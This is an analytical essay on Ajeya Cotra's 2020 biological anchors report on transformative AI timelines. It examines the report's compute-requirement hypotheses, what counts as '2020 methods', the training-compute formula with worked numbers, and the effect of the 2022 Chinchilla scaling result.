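# What the 2020 Biological Anchors Report Assumed About Scaling Existing Machine Learning Methods

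## What was the 2020 report trying to estimate?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when "transformative AI" (TAI) might arrive. Open Philanthropy used the term for AI that changes the world as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, then projected the year in which somebody could afford it. She based the computation estimate on "biological anchors", which are quantities from biology such as the computing power of a human brain.

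Open Philanthropy wanted the estimate to help it decide which grants to make. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, had written in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Cotra explained in an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), that the foundation most needed to know whether there was a good case for putting the chance of arrival within ten to twenty years in the tens of percent. If there was, it would put more money into work on risks from AI. It could also fund specific projects, because there was a fair chance that people already knew which institutions and kinds of model would matter. If the earliest plausible date had been more than thirty years away, slower projects, such as work with high-school students, would have looked better.

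Cotra later wrote in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that she had written most of the report between about May 2019 and July 2020. It was never an official publication, and a notice on the first page describes it as work in progress that does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. When Cotra posted it on the forum LessWrong in September 2020, under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called its specific numbers "very much in flux". The draft has four parts. Part 1 sets out the framework and estimates how much computation a transformative model would need to run. Part 2 covers the data needed to train it, Part 3 combines the two to estimate how much computation training it would have required in 2020, and Part 4 turns that estimate into dates and answers objections.

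### What counts as transformative

The world economy doubles roughly every 25 years. Cotra told Filan that she would call AI transformative if it made growth about ten times faster, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years. She deliberately left open what kind of software would do this, so the definition covers both a single program that can do everything a person can and many narrow systems with the same combined effect.

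That breadth makes the definition hard to forecast with, so Cotra substituted a single trained model, general enough that many copies working across the economy would bring about the acceleration. She pictured a virtual worker able to do whatever a human can do remotely, about as well and as cheaply. She thought such a worker would be sufficient and perhaps a little more than necessary. She then used the year in which training that model becomes affordable as a proxy for the year of transformative AI. She acknowledged that the two could differ. Several specialised models might bring about the acceleration sooner, and a shortage of data or suitable training environments might delay it even after the computation had become cheap enough.

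Forecasts of this type go back to the 1990s. Writers such as Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the brain, extrapolated the falling price of computers, and predicted that human-level AI would arrive when that much computing power became cheap, between about 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that these forecasts counted the computing power needed to run a brain-like program but left out the larger amount needed to find one, which in modern machine learning is done by training.

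### Training, in outline

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. One run through these operations, from input to output, is a forward pass. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in mid-2020, produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) with each forward pass, adds it to the text, and repeats. In any given type of network, each parameter takes part in a roughly fixed number of operations per pass, so bigger networks need more computation each time they run. Cotra put the number of operations per parameter between about 1 and 100 for typical designs.

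Training sets the network's parameters. They start out random, so the network's first guesses are bad. A training program measures the error, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce it, and makes all those changes. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates with about 3,000 years of reading at human speed.

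When nobody can supply the right answer in advance, researchers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and receives a score, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. No training run in 2019 used more computation than AlphaStar's, which Cotra estimates took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros.

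A model also uses computation after training, whenever someone asks it something. This is called inference-time compute. Cotra set out to forecast the compute needed for the training run.

### The four inputs

The first input is the 2020 training requirement, the least computation that would train a transformative model if researchers had only the architectures (the layouts of networks) and algorithms of that year. Cotra fixed the year because the computation needed to train a model for any task depends on the methods used. Later discoveries count toward the second input, algorithmic progress, which reduces the requirement over time at a rate she expressed as a halving time.

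The other two inputs determine how much computation a buyer could afford for a training run. The first is the price of computation, which Cotra projected would halve about every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold improvement, according to a 2022 guide from the research organisation Epoch AI. The second is willingness to spend, meaning the largest sum anyone would put into a training run. In her projection, it doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the gross domestic product of the world's largest economy.

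For any year $Y$, these combine as follows:

$$P(Y) = \Pr\left[\frac{R}{A_Y} \le F_Y \times S_Y\right]$$

Here $R$ is the 2020 training requirement in FLOP, $A_Y$ is the factor by which better algorithms have cut it since 2020, $F_Y$ is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and $S_Y$ is the number of dollars available. The left side is the compute the training run needs, and the right side is the compute a project can buy. Nobody knows $R$, so the report assigns probabilities to many possible values, and $P(Y)$ is the total probability of the values that have become affordable.

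Cotra told Filan that the spread covers about 22 orders of magnitude. She allowed much less variation in the other inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research later objected that the forecast is overconfident because it uses single fixed values for the price trend and algorithmic efficiency. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, quotes his objection with approval.

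### Six hypotheses about the first input

Most of the work went into estimating $R$. Cotra formed six hypotheses about its value, each starting from a different biological quantity, and gave each a weight.

The three anchors that together get the most weight assume a neural network that performs about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain. They differ only in the effective horizon length, which is how long a model must run, on average, to yield one useful data point in training. Cotra measures this in subjective seconds, each being the amount of model activity that corresponds to a second of human thought. A model predicting the next word of a text gets feedback almost immediately. If a model instead spends a subjective year on a novel before an overseer judges the result, that year yields only one data point, so training takes correspondingly more computation.

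| Hypothesis | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 1e28, after adjustment | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, about 32 subjective seconds per data point | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, about 9 subjective hours per data point | 3e34 | 30% |
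| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, about 1 subjective year per data point | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | None | None | 10% |

The figures come from Part 3 of Cotra's report. Epoch AI's guide gives slightly different medians for the short and long horizons. It also weights the short horizon at 15% and the long horizon at 20%, while Cotra weights them at 20% and 15%.

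The two extreme rows are simple multiplications. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 1e21 creatures were alive at any moment, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm, which performs some 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they perform 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over the roughly 1e16 seconds since neurons appeared. For the lifetime hypothesis, she assumed that a brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second and multiplied that by a billion seconds, about 32 years, to get 1e24 FLOP. She then raised the lifetime hypothesis's median a thousandfold, mainly because machine learning systems need far more experience than people do (GPT-3 was trained on around a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text).

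Cotra then adjusted the distributions, as shown in the table, because some company would presumably have trained a transformative model already if a training run the size of AlphaStar's were enough. The adjustment cut the probability of anything below 1e23 FLOP to almost zero and reduced the probability of values up to 1e27 FLOP by steadily smaller amounts. It removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, raising its median to 1e28 FLOP, and about 10% of the short-horizon distribution. The other distributions barely changed.

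The weights are judgements, and Cotra presents them as open to dispute. She regarded the long-horizon hypothesis as a "naive default" that tends to overestimate the computation needed, and put 80% on its being right or too high. The medium horizon got the largest share because she expected researchers to find ways around year-long data points, for instance by having people reward behaviour that tends to bring good results later. She also put 90% on training needing no more computation than evolution used, partly because AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolutionary history. That argument seems good, but it only concerns skills that 2020 methods had already produced.

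At Cotra's optimistic 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a training run at the lifetime median would have cost $100 billion, and one at the short-horizon median $100 trillion. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* put the cost of training on tasks where each attempt takes days, weeks or months of thinking at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly changes in the other inputs make training affordable.

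Suppose that in some year a project can spend $100 billion, a dollar buys 1e19 FLOP, and algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020. The project can buy 1e30 FLOP, which will do what 1e31 FLOP would have done with 2020 methods. That is enough to cover half of the short-horizon distribution, most of the lifetime distribution, and the lower tails of some of the others. The forecast for that year is the sum of these portions, each multiplied by its distribution's weight.

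With Cotra's own inputs, the calculation gives a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. Epoch AI reports a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and about 78% by 2100, so the probability doesn't reach 90% until next century. Ten of the remaining 22 percentage points come from the last row of the table, which covers the possibility that even evolution's 1e41 FLOP would not be enough. Cotra assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century. In 2022, she summarized her 2020 position as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

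### Why the first input matters now

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of what people now call reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Each token in the chain takes another forward pass, so a model that reasons at length uses much more computation per answer than one that replies straight away. Performance can then improve through more than repeating GPT-3's training run on a bigger scale.

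*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra's forecast date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. It treats inference-time compute as a side issue, saying its arrival was "on a parameter Cotra wasn't measuring" and probably had too small an effect to show up across so many orders of magnitude, but it gives no calculation to support this. The two factors are also harder to separate than the retrospective suggests, because a reasoning model's gains come from both a change in training and extra computation when answering, and algorithmic progress is supposed to include changes in training.

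Whether the gains belong in $R$ or $A_Y$ depends on what "2020 architectures and algorithms" covers. If reinforcement learning on written reasoning was already among the algorithms of 2020, $R$ should have accounted for it, and treating it as later progress would count it twice. If it was new, it belongs in $A_Y$. The computation a model uses to answer is harder to place, because the formula compares the cost of a training run with the budget for one and has no term for computation after training.

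## What counted as "2020 architectures and algorithms"?

The phrase "2020 architectures and algorithms" covered anything researchers could have used after a few years of work, starting from what was known in 2020. Cotra called the computation they would then have needed to train a transformative model the "technical difficulty" of training it. She defined that term in Part 1, and her uses of it in Part 3 show what it includes.

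In Part 3 she asks, for example, whether researchers in 2020 could design an unusually compact kind of network "given ~2-5 years of trying". She allows the same span for finding a way to learn from far less data, and "a few years of effort" for devising better ways to adjust a network's parameters. The 2020 training requirement is the minimum across everything researchers could come up with in that time. In symbols:

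$$R = \min_{m \in M_{2020}} C(m)$$

Here $M_{2020}$ is the set of training methods that researchers could have developed in about 2–5 years starting in 2020, and $C(m)$ is the number of FLOP that method $m$ needs to produce a transformative model. If a method would never produce one, $C(m)$ is infinite.

Cotra told Filan, in less formal terms, that her analysis assumes some amount of computation within the range of the biological anchors would be enough to train a transformative model without further discoveries. If that much had appeared overnight, researchers would have worked out how to do it within a few years. Breakthroughs might still make training cheaper and bring the date forward, but her argument didn't depend on them.

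### Frozen methods, a few years' work, or a unit of account

The phrase seems to cover more than the methods that existed in July 2020. Cotra expects a transformative model to learn new skills about as quickly as a person does, which no model of 2020 could do. She also argues over several paragraphs that researchers would probably not get the compact network in time, an argument she wouldn't have needed if the phrase excluded every method that didn't yet exist. Some of her arithmetic does fit the narrower reading. She assumes that a transformative network would perform about as many operations per parameter as the networks of 2020, and that its need for data would grow with its size much as theirs did.

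Reading the phrase as 2020 methods plus a few years of engineering fits the text much better. Under this reading, new architectures and training procedures qualify if researchers could have arrived at them quickly. Whether a technique belongs in $M_{2020}$ therefore depends on a judgement about how far away it was, not on a list of permitted techniques, and that judgement can be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

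It is also largely accurate to read the requirement as a unit of account that describes no actual project. Nobody in 2020 could have paid $100 trillion for a training run at the short-horizon median. Cotra set such obstacles aside even for much smaller models. She thought that networks trained on short tasks could take over more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, including customer service calls and routine coding, though she added that training some of them might not yet make economic or logistical sense. She claimed only that a large enough model, trained in the usual way, would do the work. By the time anyone can afford 1e31 FLOP, researchers will have better methods. The requirement works a little like a price in constant 2020 dollars, which makes different years comparable although nobody pays it.

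Cotra assigns probabilities to the claim that a run of a given size would have succeeded, though, so $R$ can't be purely a unit of account, which could not be right or wrong. The two readings are compatible. $R$ is the amount of computation needed by an imaginary project whose staff know what the field knew in 2020 and have a few years to work out how to use computation on such an enormous scale.

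It is less clear how closely the number depends on 2020. Filan asked whether somebody repeating the exercise in 2050 would have accounted for the progress made since 2020. Cotra conceded that the approach is "kind of timeless". People could have made the basic argument about the brain's computing power at any time since about 1950, and theoretical results have long suggested that the data a model needs grows roughly in proportion to its size. A forecaster in 1960 might therefore have reached the same central estimate, even though, at the rate of progress Cotra would have assumed, the computation needed for training had fallen by a factor of ten to a thousand by 2020.

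She tried to deal with this by comparing the technology of 2020 with its natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes, because the same comparison would have come out worse in 1960. She also made the distribution for model size so wide that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would make little difference overall. This width protects the forecast against small errors about the state of the art, but it also makes the estimate of $R$ too imprecise to distinguish the methods of 2020 from those of, say, 2025. The year matters mostly as the starting point for counting later improvements.

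### Where Cotra drew the line

The idea of a compact network comes from the genome hypothesis. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and a brain with at least 100 trillion connections develops from it. A similar artificial network would have about 750 million parameters but perform as much computation as a brain-scale network. It would therefore use millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with 1 to 100 in an ordinary network. Such a design would be attractive because a model with fewer parameters needs less data.

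Cotra was "quite skeptical" that researchers could quickly produce a design with a millionfold fewer parameters, for three reasons. First, an ordinary network assumes very little about the problem, so its designers needn't understand how a brain works. Cutting parameters that far would move the design a long way towards conventional programming, where the designers have to supply the knowledge themselves. Second, such a cut would save so much computation that if it were easy, people would already be doing it for language and games. Third, there was little evidence that gradient descent could search a space of such designs effectively. Cotra told Filan that attempts at something similar, in which one program searches for the architecture of another, did not seem to have worked very well.

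Cotra nevertheless gave the genome hypothesis a weight of 10%, because its number might be right for another reason. Perhaps an ordinary network must learn only a small core of behaviour from feedback over months or years, and can learn everything else from quicker feedback. The size of the genome might then indicate how small that core is. She found this version more convincing but still doubted it, and she proposed a test. Consider a model about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain that can learn an unfamiliar video game in an hour. By her usual scaling assumptions, training it would cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it. If the genome hypothesis were right, training it would cost little more than $2 million, and somebody should have done it already. The absence of such a model is reasonable evidence against the hypothesis, though this relies on her guess that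 a model of that size would be big enough.

In a footnote, Cotra extended this looseness to all the hypotheses. A hypothesis counts as having worked if researchers come up with any training run whose computation falls squarely within its range, even if the run looks nothing like the one she sketched. Each hypothesis is therefore a range of computation, and the run she described is an illustration. A technique that appears nowhere in the draft can still be part of what $R$ measures if researchers could have developed it within the allowance.

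Cotra also thought researchers would probably not manage to write by hand a learning algorithm that needs as little experience as a person does. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on about 7,000 years of play, while professional players need a few years. She suggested that people learn faster partly because they can reason about what to conclude from each experience, whereas gradient descent applies the same kind of update to every data point. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without dramatically reducing the amount of experience it needs, and she saw no quick way to do so.

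This is much of why the lifetime hypothesis gets only 5%. It could come true if, within 2–5 years, researchers found a far more efficient way for a large model to learn. It could also come true if a model far smaller than the brain were enough and could learn from feedback every few seconds, but that would require architectures much more efficient than the brain's. Cotra told Filan that the hypothesis would need "a real break from how machine learning works", and that there was not much time for one. She had no objection in principle to a radically new learning algorithm, but she left it out of her central expectations because she thought it would take too long to find.

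But she also thought a transformative model would have to learn efficiently. For a model trained in 2020 to speed up growth tenfold, the economy would have to double by about 2024. The model would have to replace people across a wide range of jobs almost at once, or accelerate research so much that another transformative technology arrived within a couple of years. Either way, it would have to learn on the job to do work that its training data had not covered.

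Her answer was meta-learning, in which training produces a model that has its own way of learning. Suppose researchers repeatedly give a model a new game and score how well it plays after an hour's practice. A model that learns faster during the hour scores higher, so gradient descent adjusts the parameters toward faster learning. The researchers write only this simple outer procedure, but the model's own way of learning may be far more sophisticated, just as natural selection, a crude process, produced animals that learn quickly.

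In 2020 meta-learning was still mostly unproven. GPT-3 could pick up many language tasks from a few examples, but Cotra noted that these were generally tasks a person would understand from the description and finish in under a minute. She thought it plausible that meta-learning had achieved so little because the models were too small and their training episodes too short, in which case more computation would solve the problem. $M_{2020}$ therefore includes methods for producing abilities that no model had yet shown, as long as known training procedures would produce them at a larger scale. This part of the definition is the most generous and has the least evidence behind it.

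A technique could exist in 2020 while the skill to use it well was still a decade or more away, and the 2020 requirement should not assume that skill. Researchers had already tried some of the ways Cotra lists to shorten the effective horizon, such as rewards from people. But she expected that exploiting them fully would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so a horizon of a few subjective minutes was more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time, but her model kept the weights on different horizon lengths fixed.

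### What the imaginary project gets for free

Cotra asks whether a run of a given size would work for researchers who already have the data and training environments it needs. $R$ therefore excludes the work of collecting the data and building the environments, which could be substantial. In one of her sketches of a long-horizon run, several copies of an agent compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting subjective years. Someone would have to build those worlds and make them varied enough to reward general intelligence.

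Running the training environments also takes computation, though Cotra expected it to take less than running the model. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her reasons. She thought abstract mathematical environments might need very little computation and still be rich enough to train a transformative model, although she was not confident of this. If training needed a detailed simulation of physics or of other creatures, she was less sure that the model would account for most of the computation, but she still thought it likely. She added that video games and the programs that play them used roughly similar amounts of computation at the time, and that the programs still had much room to improve.

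That reasoning seems fair for a model that learns by predicting text, which needs no simulated world, but it is much weaker for the evolution hypothesis. The figure of 1e41 FLOP includes only the computation in animals' nervous systems. It leaves out the oceans, bodies, predators and weather that determined which animals survived, and a project that repeated evolution on computers would need some substitute for them. Cotra pointed to ways such a project could use less computation, such as smaller populations and clearer measures of success than survival, but she had not worked out how these reductions compare with the computation needed to simulate an environment.

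The time a training run takes is another practical matter that $R$ leaves out. Filan pointed out that a computer performing 1e20 FLOP per second would need about 100,000 days, or nearly three centuries, to perform 1e30. Cotra replied that training can do much of its work in parallel. If a model must train on 100 million data points, it can often process 100,000 at once and make only 1,000 successive adjustments. She had not studied the question in depth, but thought this would probably be enough for the hypotheses that require less compute and was unsure about those that require the most.

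If each data point in a long-horizon training run lasts a subjective year, 1,000 successive adjustments to the model take 1,000 years at human speed. For the run to finish in one year, the model has to run 1,000 times faster than a person. Cotra accepted this, and expected that a long-horizon run would need thousands of forward passes per second, where about 0.1 to 10 would match human speed. At that speed, people could supervise only a tiny share of the model's training.

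### How sure was Cotra that such a run would work?

The whole forecast depends on the assumption that some training run in this range would succeed. Cotra told Filan that someone who thinks this has only a 10% chance of being true will never get more than a 10% chance of transformative AI this century from the model.

Cotra assigned 80% probability to the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less computation, after considering how these hypotheses could all be wrong. Gradient descent, and any other procedure researchers could devise in a few years, might always get stuck on poor solutions and never find a transformative model. Or the methods might work only with a model far larger than the brain or with far more than ten data points per parameter. She saw no strong reason to expect either. Simple versions of gradient descent had already produced many useful behaviours, including the use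 of language, which seems important to many transformative tasks. Models could not yet learn new skills quickly, but they were still small. She estimated that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she thought this was not obviously inconsistent with their performance.

This shows that the hypothesis fits the evidence available in 2020, but much other evidence would have fitted it too. It is hard to judge whether a program that writes essays is somewhat more capable than a bee, because their abilities are so different. Cotra recognised how much depended on intuition, and could see how someone might put the probability nearer to one third, though not much lower.

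Besides the comparison with AlphaStar, Cotra gave two other reasons for her 90% probability on the evolution hypothesis or anything requiring less compute. First, she argued that evolution was a wasteful way to search. The size of an animal population depended on how much life its habitat could support, and was probably much larger than an efficient search for intelligence would need. Luck also played a large part in which animals survived, while an artificial environment could test directly for the abilities that researchers want. Second, she argued that experts who are pessimistic about machine learning are rarely thinking of a run of 1e41 FLOP, which would be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable in 2020. Their pessimism is therefore weak evidence about whether such a run would succeed. Cotra thought a 25% chance of failure was defensible, but not 50%.

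The remaining 10% of the probability covers the case in which the biological anchors give no way to estimate how much computation training would take. Cotra considered it somewhat conservative to rule out transformative AI this century in that case, and her spreadsheet softens the assumption. She told Filan that the 10% shrinks gradually to 3% by 2100, with the lost probability going to the six hypotheses in proportion to their weights. By then, this case accounts for only about three of the 22 percentage points by which the forecast falls short of 100%. If she had kept it at 10%, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 would have been about 70% instead of about 80%.

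The shrinking percentage is her allowance for breakthroughs. In a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she describes a breakthrough as progress that reduces the technical difficulty from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Ordinary improvements affect the forecast separately, through the halving time.

### Years of work or years on the calendar?

Cotra refers to 2–5 years of "trying" in one place and of "effort" in another. She may have meant calendar time. If so, the period ended between July 2022 and July 2025, and anything researchers discovered before it ended counts as part of what 2020 methods could do.

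She may also have meant the amount of work that the researchers of 2020 could do in 2–5 years. Calendar time is then a poor measure, since the field would do that much work sooner if it grew. The researchers in the thought experiment also have all the computation from the start, so they could try ideas at scales that real laboratories would not reach for years, and might learn much earlier what works. On the other hand, Part 3 does not specify whether the work is done by a single team or the whole field, and a single team would get less done.

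A related uncertainty affects how $R$ combines with later progress. Suppose that the allowance moves forward with time, so that a project in 2025 starts from the knowledge of 2025 and has another 2–5 years to work with. Let $R_{2025}$ be the computation it needs. The gain from better algorithms is then

$$A_{2025} = \frac{R_{2020}}{R_{2025}}$$

and nothing enters the calculation twice, because both requirements include the same allowance. If the allowance applies only to 2020, an improvement made in 2023 could lower $R$ and also raise $A_Y$. The moving allowance makes better sense of the formula, but it has an awkward consequence of its own. Researchers might still need several years of work after the computation becomes affordable, unless they had done that work while waiting for the price to fall.

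None of this matters much for the forecast as a whole, because Cotra made her distribution wide enough to absorb ten years of progress and the allowance is at most five. It matters a great deal for deciding whether a particular method belongs in $R$ or in $A_Y$. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview four years and two months after the date on Cotra's draft, which is within a calendar allowance of five years but well outside a two-year allowance.

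## How did the report turn a scaled-up network into a number?

For the three neural network hypotheses, Cotra imagined an ordinary network of 2020, enlarged until it performed about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. She then multiplied the cost of running it by the amount of experience it would need in training:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the number of FLOP the network performs per subjective second. (It is unrelated to $F_Y$, the number of FLOP a dollar buys.) $H$ is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points needed to train them. Cotra gave each term a probability distribution. The central values are about 1e16 for $F$, 3e14 for $P$, 1700 for $K$ and 0.8 for $\alpha$, while $H$ ranges from one second to 32 years.

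### From computation to parameters

$F$ measures computation per subjective second, whatever the speed of the hardware. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is however long it takes to process three or four words. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's example of a model that uses 1,000 times as many FLOP per second as the brain but also reads 1,000 times as fast, so its $F$ is about the same as a person's.

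Cotra used a factor of ten over the brain because she judged the architectures of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain's. She likened $F$ to the energy a device consumes while it runs. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies were 10 to 1,000 times worse on energy consumption. A factor of ten is at the optimistic end of that range.

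To get from $F$ to $P$, she multiplied the usual 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per forward pass by the 0.1 to 10 passes per second that would match human speed. She had three rough comparisons for the number of passes. A synapse fires about 0.1 to 2 times a second. A model that handles one token per pass needs a few passes a second to keep up with human speech and reading. A model that produces one action per pass needs 4 to 10 passes a second to match human reaction times.

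The multiplication gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a network with an $F$ of 1e16 would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra leaned toward the lower counts, since researchers would try to use fewer parameters so that they needed less data. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

The ratio of 30 is one of the two places where the formula most clearly assumes that future networks will resemble those of 2020. It comes from the designs in use at the time, and Cotra acknowledged that other designs were possible. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did an enormous amount of computation with comparatively few learned parameters.

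### From parameters to data

The other such assumption is the data scaling law, $K P^{\alpha}$. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she had based the exponent largely on 2020 work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues on how language models improve with size, data and computation. Because the exponent is below one, the amount of data needed grows more slowly than the network. Doubling the parameters multiplies the data needed by about 1.7.

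For a network the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the law gives 1.7 trillion data points, or about ten per parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 300 billion tokens. At 3e14 parameters, the law gives 6.5e14 data points, or only about two per parameter.

This is a long extrapolation. Cotra's network has about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and with longer horizons each data point is hours or years of activity instead of a word. Nobody had trained a model on year-long episodes, so there was no direct evidence that the number of episodes would follow the same law. Cotra's wide distributions for $K$ and $\alpha$ partly allow for this, but they were based on evidence from much shorter tasks.

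### Effective horizon length

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, an article by the AI Futures Project, quotes Cotra's exact definition of the effective horizon length. It is the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model has made its performance better or worse. (The "time horizon" in more recent work is something else, the length of task that a model can complete.)

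Epoch AI gives the example of a model that reads a sentence and answers true or false. The model can receive a score as soon as it answers, so the horizon might be the length of the sentence.

Longer tasks are less straightforward. Suppose a model handles customer service calls and customers rate it at the end. Cotra guessed that each data point would be much shorter than a whole call, which lasts a few minutes. A large part of the training would go into learning to write sensible English, which a model can learn almost word by word, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. She points to a similar effect in OpenAI Five, which learned to play Dota 2 well with a horizon of about two minutes, even though a game takes about 20. It could do this largely because its combat tactics were good enough to make up for mediocre strategy.

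$H$ is therefore an average over many skills, and a few long data points can dominate it. If 1% of the data points last a year and the rest last a second, the average is more than three and a half days. Cotra was initially sympathetic to the view that roughly 1% or 10% of the data would have to be long. Several researchers she spoke to thought it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would take up most of the training computation, which would keep $H$ close to a second.

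She also considered a case between these, in which skills learned on short tasks partly carry over to longer ones. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the data can come from one-second tasks, the same fraction of the remainder from ten-second tasks, and so on up to billion-second tasks. If $q$ is 0.8, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If $q$ is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. Cotra was very uncertain which of these cases was right, and thought the question explained much of the disagreement about dates among the people she talked to. Researchers might also find ways to give a model quicker feedback on long tasks, which would lower $H$ further.

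She split the whole range, somewhat arbitrarily, into short, medium and long bands. Each band covers three orders of magnitude, which she treats as equally likely. The bottom of the range is close to the shortest horizons in machine learning at the time. The top is longer than our ancestors took to grow up and have children. She gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long band, but this must be a slip, because it doesn't fit a median of one year. Epoch AI gives a million seconds, about a week and a half, which does fit.

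### A worked example

Take the middle of the short band, where a data point lasts 32 subjective seconds.

1. The network has 3e14 parameters, and $(3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8}$ is about 3.8e11.
2. Multiplying by 1700 gives 6.5e14 data points.
3. At 32 seconds each, these amount to 2.1e16 subjective seconds, or some 660 million years of experience.
4. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, the training run takes about 2e32 FLOP.

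Cotra's stated median for the short horizon is 1e31 FLOP, twenty times lower than this calculation gives. The calculation also overshoots her medians for the other two bands, but by less.

| Band | Range of $H$ | Median $H$ | Product of central values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Epoch AI's figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 | 1e32 |
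| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 | 3e34 |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 | 1e37 |

The genome hypothesis uses the same formula with 7.5e8 parameters and a horizon of about five years. Its central values give roughly 3e34 FLOP, ten times Cotra's median of 3e33.

The constants do seem to be the ones she used. In her estimate for a model that learns new video games, they give her published answer of 2e25 FLOP if the model has 3e9 parameters, the number she assumes in the text. (The calculation as she wrote it out has 1e11 in that place, which would give a larger answer.)

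Some of the gap could come from combining wide distributions, since the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. But this cannot explain why the gap shrinks from the short band to the long one. If the bands differ only in $H$, the long-horizon median should be exactly a million times the short-horizon median, whatever the other terms are. Cotra's medians differ by a factor of ten million, and Epoch AI's by a factor of a hundred thousand.

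A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update cites a median of 22 trillion data points from the draft. With that number, the short horizon would need 7e30 FLOP, which is close to her median, but the long horizon would need 7e36 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of hers. Cotra doesn't explain the difference in Part 3. When she posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that it might well contain errors.

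The gap makes little difference to the overall forecast, because at the rates Cotra assumed for prices, spending and algorithms, a twentyfold increase in what a project can train takes three to four years.

### What the 2022 scaling result changed

In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a different data law. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that the best way to use a growing computation budget is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* shared their abstract on the Alignment Forum and asked what it implied for Cotra's forecast.

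They tested this with a new model, Chinchilla, which used the same amount of computation as their earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and trained on four times as much data. It did better than both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

In Cotra's terms, the result raises $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so $K$ becomes 20. A network with 3e14 parameters then needs 6e15 data points, about nine times as many as before. This raises the worked example from 2e32 to 2e33 FLOP. Jacob Hilton, commenting on the post, similarly calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would need ten times more computation than Cotra had estimated, which would push the forecast back by a few years.

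Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the discovery should bring the date forward, because it showed how to reach any given level of performance with less computation. nostalgebraist agreed that the real date should be earlier, leaving aside the difficulty of finding enough data. But Cotra's forecast still moves later, because she sets the number of parameters by comparison with the brain. The forecast therefore always requires what nostalgebraist called a "sufficiently expensive model", however good models that use less computation become.

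This is a defect in the formula. The 2020 training requirement is the least computation that any available method would need, so finding a method that needs less computation should not by itself raise it. DeepMind's result also appeared only 20 months after the date on Cotra's draft, within even a two-year allowance for further work, so it belongs among the methods of 2020. A forecaster can make the result lower the requirement only by reducing $P$, as Kokotajlo suggested, and then the brain no longer determines how big the model must be.

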